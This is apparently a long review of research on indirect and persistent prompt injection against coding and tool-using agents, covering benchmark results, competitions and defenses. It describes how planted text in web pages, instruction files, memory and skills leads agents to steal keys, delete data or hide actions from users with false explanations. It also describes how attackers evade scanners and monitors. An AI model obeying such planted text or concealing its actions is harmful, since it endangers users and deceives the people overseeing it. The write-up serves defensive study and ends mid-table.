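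Much of ECLIPSE's success comes from the attacker's control over the tools. On DeepSeek with the filter on, the full attack worked 69.2% of the time, but only 27.5% of the time when the attacker could write the request but not control the tools.

Zhao and colleagues also tested more specialized defenses. Attacks still succeeded 85.8% of the time with a detector that screens the request, 52.5% with a defense that isolates suspicious tool descriptions, and 43.3% with a monitor that checks the whole run. The monitor probably did better because it could connect steps that looked harmless on their own, but early steps often contained little evidence of an attack. SecAlign, which gives the model extra training against injection, reduced the success rate to 0.8%, but Zhao and colleagues warn that the trained model may simply have become worse at finishing long tasks, including the attacker's.

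### Checking where a value came from

CaMeL fixes an agent's plan before the agent reads untrusted text, so it is hard to use when the right next step depends on what the agent finds. *ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent revise its plan and instead checks the values the agent uses in its actions.

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarize a document and send the summary to Lily, whose address is in an email from her. Before the agent starts, a separate model reads the user's request and sets a rule for each risky value, such as the recipient of an email or a payment. Here, the address must appear in the request or in a message from Lily. As the agent works, ordinary software records where each text came from, using evidence such as the verified sender and ignoring any description the text gives of itself. When the agent tries to send the summary, the software blocks the email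 unless the address appears in a source the rule accepts.

Ma and colleagues tested the defense ROPE on AgentLAB's task-injection cases. Without a defense, the attacks succeeded 71.0% of the time on GPT-4o-mini, 69.8% on Qwen3-235B and 28.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. ROPE reduced the rate to 0.0% on all three models.

Spreading the attack over many steps doesn't help the attacker here. Several planted texts can change what the agent reads, when it reads it and what it tries to do next. But if the attacker wants the summary sent to his own address, the address still has to come from something he wrote, however many persuasive messages he plants.

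ROPE reduces how much useful work the agents complete. Under attack, agents with ROPE completed 40.9% of the users' tasks on GPT-4o-mini, 47.2% on Qwen3-235B and 45.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. With no attack and no defense, agents completed 60.5% to 86.8%, depending on the model, though the attacks may account for some of that difference. With the other defenses that stopped every attack, agents completed at most 35.4% on any of the models.

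A separate test without attacks better isolates how much the defenses reduce task completion. On AgentDyn, a benchmark of open-ended tasks that require the agent to replan, GPT-4o-mini completed 46.7% of tasks alone and 36.7% with ROPE. CaMeL completed none, which supports the worry that planning everything in advance doesn't suit this kind of work.

Many of the lost tasks involve information that only an outsider can supply. In one, the user asked the agent to download an electricity bill from a website and pay it. The account number appeared only in the bill, and ROPE blocked the payment because it could not distinguish a genuine number from one an attacker had inserted. Across the study's two benchmarks, ROPE refused an action in 96 of the failed tasks that contained no attack, and 83 of those refusals were of this type.

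ROPE assumes that the tools and their descriptions are trustworthy, so it doesn't defend against the attacker in ECLIPSE. It also can't check whether free text is harmful. In the tests with unstaged attacks, 21 succeeded because the harmful part was in a message to a recipient the user had chosen, such as a phishing link sent to a colleague. The signing-key attack described earlier would probably succeed too, because code is free text and the agent writes the edit itself.

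### Keeping a record of the run

*Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), by the AgentLAB team and a colleague at Cisco, describes another approach. A small second model keeps notes on the user's intent and anything suspicious that has happened so far. It checks each action against these notes before the agent may carry it out. In one example, an agent finds a confidential strategy document, looks up someone outside the company and tries to email the document to that person. The second model allows the first two steps and blocks the third.

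The team first tested this on tool chaining, where the attacker is the user. Attack success fell from 100.0% to 8.3%, and the agent still completed 17 of 18 harmless tasks (94.4%), though this is a small sample.

They then used AgentLAB's staged injection, with these results:

| Model | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, with shadow memory | Harmless tasks completed, undefended | Harmless tasks completed, with shadow memory |
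|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 98.2% | 0.0% | 62.2% | 59.5% |
| Llama-3.3 | 92.9% | 0.0% | 75.7% | 73.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 92.9% | 0.0% | 86.5% | 86.5% |

The defense blocks few harmless tasks only because it was trained. An untrained version also stopped every tool-chaining attack, but only by blocking all the harmless tasks too. The trained version was tested on new cases, but with the same kinds of attack and in the same two simulated environments as in its training, so it may do less well against an unfamiliar attack. ROPE's check doesn't have this weakness because it doesn't rely on recognizing attacks.

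Wang and colleagues also gave the attacker access to the monitor's notes and its reasons for each refusal. Tool chaining then succeeded up to 25.0% of the time, while staged injection stayed at 0.0%. They attribute the difference to the malicious user's ability to invent a cover story, for example that a file is an old copy and safe to delete, which nothing in the run contradicts. An outsider can't change the user's request, so the monitor can still compare the injected task with it.

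Shadow memory seems to reduce task completion less than ROPE does, but the two papers are hard to compare. ROPE's completion rates on the staged attacks come from runs under attack, while shadow memory's come from runs without an attack. The papers also report different success rates for the staged attack on undefended GPT-4o-mini, 71.0% in one and 98.2% in the other.

Both papers also tested MELON, a defense that runs the agent again with the user's request masked and blocks any action that still occurs. On Qwen3-235B, Ma and colleagues found that at most 0.4% of staged attacks got past it, while Wang and colleagues found that 58.9% did. They used different selections of cases and may have set MELON up differently. Such a large gap for the same defense and model is a reason for some caution about a 0% result from one laboratory.

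### How long the "long" tasks are

LASE-Bench tasks are long compared with those in earlier benchmarks, but a single request to Codex can take hundreds of tool calls. Of the 120 tasks, 49 take five tool calls and 67 take six or more, and the test stops any run after 30. The average task is about half as long as the ten-call bug fix described earlier. In the injection tests by Wang and colleagues, the agents made up to 18 tool calls per task, and the longest tool-chaining attack had 24 turns.

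It isn't safe to assume that results from six calls hold for three hundred, because some events, such as compaction of the earlier history, happen only in long sessions. Compaction might remove the planted text, or it might keep the attacker's instruction in a summary that no longer shows where it came from.

Even without compaction, a planted instruction might lose influence as the agent reads more. It might also gain influence if the agent has already acted on it and treats those actions as part of the job. *LongPIBench* (2026), a benchmark of injections in long documents, found that the amount of harmless text around an injection affects the outcome, but doesn't establish why. The model receives the whole document at once and makes no tool calls, so the tests can't show what happens when the text arrives over hours of work.

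False alarms could also become a bigger problem in longer runs. Suppose a monitor wrongly blocks 1% of harmless actions and each mistake ends the task. If the mistakes are independent, about 94% of six-call tasks will finish, but only about 13% of 200-call tasks will. A defense that disrupts few tasks on a benchmark could therefore be unusable for a day's work in a large project. Its developers would have to make it far more accurate or let the agent recover from a refusal. Wang and colleagues list longer runs and coding agents as future work.

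### Does length itself raise the risk?

These studies provide good evidence that multi-step attacks work, at least in simulations, and that some models resist a crude instruction much better than one introduced in stages. The evidence that a longer task is riskier in itself is much weaker.

Zhao and colleagues made the most direct comparison by running ECLIPSE and five other attacks on SHADE-Arena, a benchmark in which, by their count, every task needs fewer than five calls. All the runs used DeepSeek with the filter on. ECLIPSE succeeded less often on SHADE-Arena (58.1%) than on LASE-Bench (69.2%). But an attack that revises its instruction as the agent works did much better on SHADE-Arena's shorter tasks (57.7% against 25.8%), as did one that relies on a malicious tool (52.7% against 31.7%). The two benchmarks also have different tasks, so length may not explain any of these differences.

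Wang and colleagues grouped attacks run without defenses by number of turns, again counting the attacker's moves. Tool chaining succeeded 89.7% of the time with one or two turns and 100% with five or more. Staged injection also succeeded more often with more turns. Attacks with more turns may have differed in other ways too.

A better test would keep the user's task and the planted text the same and change one thing at a time. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) uses this sort of design, placing the same text in the output of an earlier or later tool call. It has 20 scenarios, so a different outcome in one of them moves the success rate by five percentage points, and the test could easily miss a modest effect, though it can reveal a large one.

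Researchers have also started studying the products themselves. *Blocking at the Boundary* (2026) collected 320 successful runs without attacks from each of Claude Code and Codex, then used them to design staged attacks. It kept an attack only if the run contained at least two linked harmful steps and the agent still completed at least part of the user's task. The resulting attacks are realistic cases for testing a defense, including some a user might not notice. They can't show how often an attack on either product would succeed, because attempts that didn't meet these criteria were excluded.

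Someone deciding how much to delegate can usefully compare one task of 200 calls with forty tasks of five calls that read the same material. Both give an attacker the same number of places to plant text, but in the long task, text planted early may still be in the context when the agent opens a new file or gains a new permission. If length itself makes a task more dangerous, this is a likely reason, and tasks of five or six calls are too short to test it.

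## Experiments with planted instructions that persist

Most of the attacks in these benchmarks end when the user's task ends. But if planted text gets into an instruction file, a memory note or an installed skill, the harness can load it again in later sessions. An agent may then follow instructions from a hostile page days after reading it, during an unrelated task. AgentLAB's memory-poisoning cases tested a simple form of this. Other studies examine it in more detail, and several use Codex, Claude Code or OpenClaw.

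### How one contact becomes a standing rule

*Bad Memory* (Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) compares persistent injection to cross-site scripting, an older attack in which a website passes an attacker's code to other people's browsers. An ordinary indirect injection resembles reflected cross-site scripting, in which the code runs only when a visitor makes a particular request, for example by clicking a doctored link. The injection likewise needs a task that brings in the hostile text. An injection saved in an agent's files resembles stored cross-site scripting, in which the attacker saves the code on the site, perhaps in a comment, and it runs for everyone who opens the page.

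*AutoRedClaw* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to compare proposals from two vendors, and text on one vendor's web page leads the agent to install a skill the user didn't ask for. The skill stays in the agent's collection and could steal the user's login tokens in a later session.

When planted text re-enters an agent's context depends on where it is stored. A rule in an instruction file is in the context of every session, whereas a skill's full text enters only when the agent uses the skill. Some memory systems retrieve notes that match the user's request. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) describes an attack on such a system, in which a poisoned note has no effect until the user makes a request similar to the one the attacker planned for, such as scheduling a meeting. The user may never make that request, and the system may delete or rewrite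 the note first.

Saving injected text from a web page into an instruction file can also give it more authority, because it then sits among the user's own rules. Gadgil and colleagues point out that agents trust these files as if the user had written all of them. Some harnesses put the files in the system prompt, according to Li and colleagues. The small experiment by Bouras and colleagues fits this account, since their agent followed an injected instruction much more often from AGENTS.md than from a code comment.

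### Why the source is hard to trace

A persistent injection can be harder to trace than an ordinary one, where the hostile text and the harmful action both appear in the record of one session. The session in which the harm occurs may contain only a harmless request and a file from the user's own machine that holds the planted rule. The investigator then has to work out when the rule entered the file and what the agent had been reading at the time. The page it came from may be gone by then, and *MemHarmBench* (2026) notes that an agent can go on applying a rule after its original source has been removed.

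Version control, which records each change to a project's files, can help. It usually covers an instruction file in the project folder but not the memory that a harness stores elsewhere, which Gadgil and colleagues describe as opaque to the user. Even a complete record may only show that the agent made the edit, which may not look suspicious because agents often update these files as part of their normal work.

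The delay can also make an attack look like an ordinary mistake. In one OpenClaw experiment, a user asked the agent to free disk space, and it deleted the folder that held a project's entire version history. A skill installed earlier had described such folders as disposable. Someone who read only the request and the deletion would probably blame a careless agent or a vague user.

### Testing the two stages separately

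A persistent attack has to get its text into the agent's files and then get the agent to act on it in a later session. Li and colleagues call these stages "inject" and "trigger". Their program AutoRedClaw writes test cases for both, along with the files and working web pages that each case needs.

In an inject case, the agent's files are clean, and the malicious text is in material that the user's task requires. The attack succeeds if a specified malicious phrase appears in the target file or the agent installs the malicious skill. In a trigger case, the malicious text is already in the agent's files. The agent gets an ordinary task, and the attack succeeds if the agent takes the harmful action. Software checks the files and records afterward, so the result does not depend on what the agent reports.

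From these cases, Li and colleagues built RedClaw-Bench, a set of 330 test cases. It has 30 inject and 30 trigger cases for each of five kinds of persistent state: AGENTS.md, long-term memory, a user profile, skills, and SOUL.md, which describes the agent's personality and limits. The other 30 cases are ordinary injections that begin and end in one session. Li and colleagues tested seven harnesses and four models, though not every combination. They ran Codex only with GPT-5.4 and Claude Code only with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and their persistent attacks on these two harnesses used only the cases for instruction files and skills.

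The table gives the success rates for instruction files, which are CLAUDE.md in Claude Code and AGENTS.md in the others. The last column is the product of the two rates.

| Harness and model | Text entered the file | Agent acted on planted text | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 60.0% | 42% |
| OpenClaw, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.0% | 86.7% | 61% |
| OpenClaw, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.7% | 86.7% | 49% |
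| OpenClaw, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 86.7% | 96.7% | 84% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 76.7% | 63.3% | 49% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43.3% | 13.3% | 6% |

The attack succeeds only if both stages do. If the text enters the file with probability w and the agent later acts on it with probability t, the attack succeeds with probability w × t, which cannot be higher than either. An agent that often saves hostile text but seldom obeys it may be safer than one that does both at moderate rates.

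Multiplying the success rates of the inject and trigger stages gives only a rough estimate of how often a full attack would succeed, because Li and colleagues did not run the stages as one continuous attack. The trigger cases used planted text written for that stage, but in a real attack the text would be whatever the agent had saved. Wording that works at one stage may not work at the other. On OpenClaw, attacks that pass off false or malicious notes as verified information succeeded 19.0% of the time at the inject stage and 66.7% at the trigger stage. A real attack also requires the user to give the agent a suitable task later, which the trigger cases supply.

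On the other hand, a planted rule may get many chances to work. If Claude Code's 13.3% success rate applied independently to every session, the chance of at least one success in ten sessions would be about 76%. But the rate comes from 4 successes in 30 different cases. If those four always work and the other 26 never do, extra sessions make no difference. Running each case many times would show how much extra sessions raise the chance of success.

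Across the five general-agent harnesses, SOUL.md was the easiest text file to poison. Li and colleagues suggest this is because agents treat it as less sensitive. AGENTS.md was the most dangerous once poisoned. Skills were usually the hardest to plant, because the agent has to find a package, sometimes download it, and then install it, and any of these steps can fail.

### How selection affects the scores

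AutoRedClaw kept a case only if the attack worked in a trial run on OpenClaw with DeepSeek V4 Pro. After it had generated 1,500 cases, 20.1% of the inject cases and 46.1% of the trigger cases had passed. On the finished benchmark, attacks on the same setup succeeded in 81.3% of inject cases and 90.7% of trigger cases. Selection therefore raised this setup's inject score about fourfold and its trigger score about twofold, compared with counting every generated case.

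The lower figures probably understate the risk, because some rejected cases were faulty. For example, a needed file was missing or the hostile text was somewhere the agent had no reason to look. A test of all the sound cases would probably give a result between the two figures. Every case in the benchmark had already worked once on this pair, but the scores are still below 100%. Almost a fifth of the inject attacks failed when repeated, so a single run is an unreliable guide to any one case.

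The effect on other models is harder to estimate. On OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, 64.7% of the inject cases succeeded. If the benchmark is typical of the cases that passed, at least 13% of everything AutoRedClaw generated would work on this model (0.201 × 0.647). The figure would be higher if some of the rejected attacks would also have worked on it.

RedClaw-Bench contains only attacks that had already worked on an agent, so its attack success rates are likely to be higher than those of other benchmarks. Li and colleagues report that GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell for no more than 1% of the attacks in AgentDojo and AgentDyn, and they call those benchmarks outdated for agents like OpenClaw. Neither benchmark tests persistent state as RedClaw-Bench does, which supports their criticism. But the way its attacks were selected makes RedClaw-Bench better suited to comparing defenses than to estimating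 how often an attacker would succeed.

By the time the study appeared, the makers of all four models had released newer ones. Zhao and colleagues, for example, had already tested Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. Newer models may resist these attacks better, but AutoRedClaw could generate new attacks for them.

### Codex and Claude Code

The attack succeeded against Codex in 7 of the 30 same-session cases (23.3%) and against Claude Code in 5 (16.7%). With so few cases, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at about 12–41% for Codex and 7–34% for Claude Code.

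The two agents' results differ by two cases, which does not establish that either product resists ordinary injection better. Because both agents faced the same 30 attacks, comparing them case by case can be more precise than comparing the two intervals, but it doesn't help much here. Suppose that two attacks worked only on Codex and none worked only on Claude Code. If the agents were equally safe, two attacks that each worked on only one agent would still both favor the same agent half the time, just as two coin tosses match half the time.

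When malicious text was already in an instruction file or a skill, it worked on Codex in 39 of 60 cases (65.0%, confidence interval about 52–76%) and on Claude Code in 13 of 60 (21.7%, confidence interval about 13–34%). The intervals do not overlap, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance alone. But each product ran its own maker's model, so the result alone does not show whether the model or the harness caused the gap.

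The OpenClaw results suggest that the harness accounted for most of the difference. In OpenClaw, the attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 69.3% of the trigger cases, compared with 44.7% for GPT-5.4. Attacks through planted instruction files succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.5 86.7% of the time in OpenClaw but only 13.3% of the time in Claude Code.

Part of the reason may be that Claude Code completed fewer of the users' tasks. In the CLAUDE.md trigger cases it completed 36.7% of them, while the same model in OpenClaw completed 83.3%. An agent that stops halfway may never reach the step the attacker wanted to change. A low attack success rate is more reassuring when the agent still completes most of its ordinary work. The published rates don't show how many of the 26 failed attacks were refusals and how many were unfinished jobs. The cases also came from a program that tested them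 on OpenClaw, so they may suit OpenClaw's tools better.

### Getting text into the files

Researchers disagree about how easy it is to make an agent poison its own files. Gadgil and colleagues tested Claude Code with Claude Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.7, and Codex with GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5. They report that untrusted content rarely made an agent overwrite its own instruction files, but that malicious rules already in those files could affect current and later sessions. One such rule required the agent to add code, presented as part of a license check, to every new Python file. The code would read the user's private login key and print it.

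That seems to conflict with RedClaw-Bench, where hostile text entered Codex's AGENTS.md in 76.7% of the inject cases. The newer models may be more resistant, but the tests also differed a lot. Gadgil and colleagues tried to plant text this way only in an early exploration and excluded the question from their main study. Li and colleagues generated many attacks and kept the ones that worked on OpenClaw. A few failed attempts are weak evidence that an attacker who can try hundreds of versions would also fail.

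The wording of a planted instruction may also affect whether an agent stores it. *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026) tested attacks on the memory of Claude Code and OpenClaw. On Claude Code, 83.0% of the planted instructions entered memory when written in the first person, compared with 54.4% in the second person and 48.1% in an impersonal style. First-person text may be easier to plant because it looks like one of the agent's own notes.

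How a system writes its notes also affects whether a planted instruction gets into memory. *From Storage to Steering* (Xu, Zhu et al., 2026) compared agents that saved an instruction directly with agents that summarized a conversation before saving it. Direct saving preserved the malicious instruction in 97.2% to 100% of trials, depending on the model, while summarizing preserved it in 61.1% to 63.9%. Once in memory, the instruction changed the agent's later behavior every time, so summarizing made the whole attack less successful only because it sometimes dropped the instruction.

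### How long the influence lasts

Xu and colleagues studied agents built with the developer toolkits LangChain and LlamaIndex, not Codex, Claude Code or OpenClaw. The agents used GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The attacker talked to the agent and got it to save a preference, such as choosing a risky tool over a safe one. The researchers then cleared the conversation and gave the agent an ordinary task. If the agent still chose the risky tool, the cause had to be its memory.

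The agent chose the risky tool in 97.2% to 100% of these trials. In another set, a stored instruction to change the order of steps, such as by skipping a check that should come before a transfer, worked in 52.8% to 69.4% of trials. Neither failure occurred when the agent had no added memory or a harmless one. Adding 100 harmless notes to memory lowered the tool attack's success rate only slightly, to between 91.7% and 100%.

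The agents still chose the risky tool in every trial after more than 30 rounds, even though nobody repeated the instruction. In a separate test, the researchers corrected the agent after it made a mistake, but it repeated the mistake whenever a later task retrieved the stored instruction. A user who only tells the agent to stop may therefore think the problem is fixed while the instruction is still stored.

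These rates are high partly because the agents' memory is meant to retain what users prefer, such as a particular tool. The default setup also included an instruction to put stored preferences ahead of the model's normal guidelines, but the success rate was still at least 94.4% without it. The attacker spoke to the agent directly, so the study is better evidence of how long a false preference lasts than of how often a stranger's web page could plant one.

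*When Malicious Instructions Persist* also found no general decline in the attack's success against Claude Code and OpenClaw after further rounds of harmless use, although success dropped in some scenarios. In AutoRedClaw, Li and colleagues leave the study of how poisoned files change over many sessions for future work, so RedClaw-Bench can't show whether an agent that keeps editing its files eventually removes a bad rule or makes it more prominent.

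### When the user installs the guidance

If a user downloads a malicious rule file or skill that someone else has shared, the user carries out the inject stage for the attacker, who doesn't have to trick the agent into saving anything.

OpenClaw lets a skill add guidance to the agent's context at startup, before the user has typed anything. For *Trojan's Whisper*, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) wrote 26 malicious skills that used this feature. The skills described harmful actions as normal good practice instead of openly commanding them, and discouraged the agent from asking for confirmation. One of these skills led to the deletion of the version history. Another described collecting stored credentials as part of a safe backup, so when the user asked for help moving to a new computer, the agent packed the user's keys into a single archive.

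The researchers tested each skill with two ordinary requests on six models, for a total of 312 runs. The attacks succeeded between 16.0% and 64.2% of the time, depending on the model, and the agent carried out most of the harmful actions without asking. But only ten of the skills were designed to make the agent act harmfully, while eight were designed to produce unsafe advice and eight to add material such as advertising, so the overall rates include some fairly minor successes. The requests were deliberately vague, which gave the planted guidance more room to influence the result.

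The paper's introduction reports 78 prompts, but the abstract and the 312 runs fit 52. The introduction also reports success rates of up to 89%, while the abstract gives 64.2%. Neither 16.0% nor 64.2% matches a whole number of successes out of 52, so they may be averages over categories of attack. In a comparison without the skills, which used only DeepSeek-V3, some attacks still succeeded in three of the six categories, so the skills may not be responsible for every success.

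An earlier paper, *Your AI, My Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), showed that coding agents can follow malicious instructions planted in coding rule files. Its test, AIShellJack, adds one of 314 such instructions to a rule file and asks the agent to refactor a project (reorganize its code without changing what it does). The paper tested 2025 versions of Cursor and GitHub Copilot on five real projects. Cursor's automatic mode carried out 66.9% to 84.1% of the attacks, depending on the project.

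On one of the projects, they also compared the editors running the same models. With Claude 4 Sonnet, the attacks succeeded 69.1% of the time in Cursor and 52.2% in Copilot. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the rates were 76.8% and 41.1%. As in RedClaw-Bench, the software around the model seems to make a large difference.

Both editors could run commands without approval, so the test did not measure how often a user would have stopped one. The researchers ran each attack once and counted some partial successes, but in a manual check, 89.6% of the attacks counted as successful had fully carried out the intended action. The actions also varied in seriousness, and in Cursor's automatic mode those that gathered information about the system succeeded 91.1% of the time, compared with 55.6% for those that sent data out.

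The user's request made little difference. The researchers tried a set of 20 attacks with each of five requests, some of which did not mention the rule file, and between 15 and 19 attacks succeeded each time. The wording of the attack mattered far more. The original wording succeeded 15 times. Of two versions that left out parts of its framing, one succeeded once and the other never did. The high success rates therefore apply to well-framed attacks and would not hold for just any hostile sentence in a rule file.

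AIShellJack also tested attacks that create lasting access outside the agent, for example by adding a scheduled job to the computer. These succeeded 62.7% of the time in Cursor's automatic mode. Deleting the rule file afterwards would not remove that access. Taking away the agent's terminal access may not be enough to stop an attack. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) notes that an agent can put malicious calls into source code, which the developer later runs as part of normal work.

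### Defenses

Checking skills before installation did little against the startup attacks. Of the 26 malicious skills in *Trojan's Whisper*, a scanner that looks for dangerous patterns flagged one, a method that combined scanning with a language model flagged one, and LLM Guard, an open-source filter, flagged none. A commercial service gave the ten high-risk skills an average risk score of 19.75 out of 100, compared with 100 for a popular skill that openly modifies the system. The researchers had refined the malicious skills against a simulated security reviewer, so these results show that a careful attacker can avoid such checks, though the checks might still catch a less careful one.

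Another defense separates system rules from user preferences and tells the model that the rules always take priority. Xu and colleagues tested this against the stored preference for a risky tool. On LangChain, it reduced the attack's success rate to 8.3% on GPT-5 mini and 2.8% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but only to 63.9% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. On LlamaIndex, the rates were 5.6%, 58.3% and 100%, in the same order. This defense relies on the model to follow that priority, and sometimes the model treated a strongly worded preference as a rule. A rule that the harness enforced would not depend on the model's obedience.

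Stricter harnesses can help at both stages, but they may complete fewer tasks. Li and colleagues tested SeClaw, a harness designed for security, on the same cases as OpenClaw. Averaged over four models, hostile text entered SeClaw's files or skills in 13.0% of cases, compared with 65.7% for OpenClaw. Planted text worked 10.5% of the time in SeClaw and 69.2% in OpenClaw. SeClaw completed about half the users' tasks, while OpenClaw completed 78.5% in the inject cases and 72.9% in the trigger cases.

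A defense can also check each action just before it runs, regardless of where the instruction came from. *Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand* (Shan, Xin and colleagues, 2026) tested such a system on OpenClaw. The system allows familiar safe commands, looks for signs of disguised or dangerous ones, and checks whether the action stays inside the sandbox. Under the strict setting used in the tests, actions of medium or higher risk need a person's approval and do not run if nobody answers.

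The researchers tested six models on 47 malicious scenarios. The choice of model affected the share of attacks blocked far more than the added layer did. Without the layer, the share ranged from 17.0% on DeepSeek V3.2 to 83.0% on Claude Opus 4.6. With it, the range was 19.1% to 91.5%. GPT-5.3 Codex improved the most, blocking eight more attacks, while DeepSeek and Gemini 3.1 Pro each blocked only one more.

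Even these gains may be slightly overstated. Shan and colleagues added the newly blocked attacks to those blocked in the first test, so an attack that failed without the layer but succeeded with it would still count as blocked. Random variation between runs can therefore raise the combined score but not lower it.

The study also provides little evidence about injection, let alone persistent injection. It reports individual results for one indirect injection, in which a file the user wanted summarized contained instructions to send out private settings. Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3 Max refused with or without the layer. Kimi K2.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 carried out the instructions in both cases.

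The layer checks each tool call without a record of earlier steps. It could still stop an obviously dangerous command caused by a poisoned file. But if the file causes a routine-looking action several sessions later, the layer can't connect that action to the page that planted the rule. A person asked to approve the action would have the same problem unless the approval prompt showed where the instruction came from. Shan and colleagues call their system "human-in-the-loop", but they left tests with real people making the approval decisions to future work.

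## Red-team tests of attack success and concealment

In a red-team test, people play the attacker and try to make a system fail. The security company Gray Swan AI ran a large public red-team test for indirect prompt injection, with $40,000 in prizes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) reports the results. Over three weeks, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 attempts succeeded.

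The agent used tools for jobs such as shopping or home automation in 18 of the competition's 41 scenarios, worked on code in 15, and operated a graphical interface in 8. Each scenario began with a harmless user request and a record of the agent's work so far. The participant wrote part of one item the agent was about to read, such as a customer review or a comment in a file. The agent then had one turn to respond, which could include several tool calls.

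Attacks succeeded against every model, most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5% of attempts) and least often against Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5%). Participants successfully attacked Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios of the main rounds and Opus 4.5 in 13 of them. More capable models were not reliably safer. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 have similar scores on a hard science exam, but attacks on Kimi K2 succeeded only 4.8% of the time.

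These rates depend on how the organizers counted. An attempt was one try at one model, and participants could see the agent's reply before deciding whether to submit the attack for judging. About 3% of attempts succeeded, compared with about 13% of the 67,634 submissions. The attempts include experiments by beginners, and the 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity.

Participants also saw the whole earlier conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause, advantages that most real attackers lack. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is in a single turn. That seems too strong, because an average over 464 people of mixed ability can be well below what the best of them would achieve.

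The companies whose models were attacked were also involved in the competition. Anthropic, whose models had the lowest rates, proposed it and made suggestions about its design. But participants did not know which model they were attacking, so they are unlikely to have favored one company.

### Concealment as a second goal

Participants had to make the agent do something harmful and hide it from the user. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to check for urgent emails. Text in a marketing email leads the agent to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The user sees an ordinary summary and misses the deadline.

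Software checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action. A language model then scored the agent's final turn from 0 to 10 on each criterion, and the attack passed only if every score reached a set threshold. One criterion was always that the reply showed no awareness of the attack. Some scenarios also required the agent to give the user a false explanation, for example that a destructive command was routine maintenance. Thirty-two scenarios used both checks. Seven used only the check on the action, so the total of 8,648 may include some attacks that a user would have noticed.

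The headline rates understate how often the agents did harm because they count only attempts that also met the second goal. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its reply also met the second goal in about 53% of those cases, which gives the reported 8.5%. Opus 4.5's reply met the second goal in 23.7% of the cases where it took the harmful action. Its reported rate of 0.5% implies that it took the harmful action in about 2% of attempts, about four times the reported rate.

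In the other three quarters of those cases, the user might not have received a clear warning. A reply could fail the check because it openly described the attack, but also because it sounded slightly uncertain or gave no false excuse. If the agent has already sent a file to a stranger, a warning cannot undo that, but it lets the user know to change any passwords in the file.

Users can often open the record of the agent's tool calls, but Dziemian and colleagues argue that these records are too long and complicated for people to inspect effectively. The competition tested neither this claim nor whether a programmer would notice a backdoor (a hidden way into a program) by reading the changed code. Someone who reviews every line has a better chance of noticing one than someone who reads only the agent's summary.

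*CodeIPI*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, is a small test for coding agents, with 35 samples that contain an injection and 10 that don't. It measures how often an agent that resists an injection also tells the user about it. This matters because an agent that silently ignores a hostile bug report leaves it in place for the next agent, which may be easier to fool.

### Results for coding agents

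Attacks succeeded in 2.51% of attempts against coding agents, 3.13% against agents that operated a graphical interface, and 4.82% against the other tool-using agents. The 95% confidence interval for coding is narrow (2.41% to 2.62%) because there were so many attempts, but it reflects only chance variation among those attempts. There were just 15 coding scenarios, so the average for a different set of coding tasks could easily fall outside that interval.

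The organizers built the coding scenarios from real open-source projects and records of real coding sessions, while a language model simulated some of the tools in other scenarios. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the realistic sessions may have looked more like the models' safety training data. If so, the lower rate may not hold for unfamiliar coding work. Participants also divided their efforts unevenly, so differences in skill or persistence may explain part of the gap.

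RedClaw-Bench reported much higher success rates than the competition for same-session injections against Codex and Claude Code, but it included only attacks that had already worked once, while the competition counted every failed experiment. The competition also tested models without the harnesses of those products. The organizers asked for the vendors' separate filters to be off, and most of the models ran without extended reasoning. That may have made some of them easier to attack. When successful attacks were later rerun on Kimi K2, 30% worked with reasoning on and 35% with it off.

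### Attacks that work on several models

After the competition, the organizers ran 2,679 successful attacks against all 13 models and two others. Success rates ranged from 2.5% on Opus 4.5 to 53% on Qwen3 VL. These rates are much higher than those in the competition because every attack had already succeeded against at least one model.

Attacks that succeeded against a strong model often worked on weaker ones. The 44 attacks that succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that succeeded against Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. Dziemian and colleagues infer that attacks that get past strong safety training exploit a more basic weakness in how models follow instructions.

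This may also be partly because Opus 4.5 failed in only about a third of the scenarios, and these may be the ones in which every model is easy to fool. Comparing attacks from strong and weak models within the same scenario would help separate the two explanations.

Attackers don't need to know which model a victim uses. They can develop an attack on the strongest model they have access to and expect it to work on many others. One participant wrote 63 successful attacks by making small changes to a single template, and together they worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Even if a company runs several different models as a safeguard, one text may therefore get past all of them.

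A strong model may resist every attack developed on a weak model and still fail against attacks developed for the strong model itself, so testing only with transferred attacks can overstate its security.

### The Trajectory Labs test

The competition tested models on their own. A smaller test in July 2026 covered Claude Code and Codex, including automated review, in which a second model decides whether an action may run. Anthropic commissioned the test from Trajectory Labs and published the results in August in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The test ran 72 injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, ten times each. In real use, a successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as data theft or financial fraud.

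The counts in this table follow from the published percentages:

| Model and product | Permissions | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
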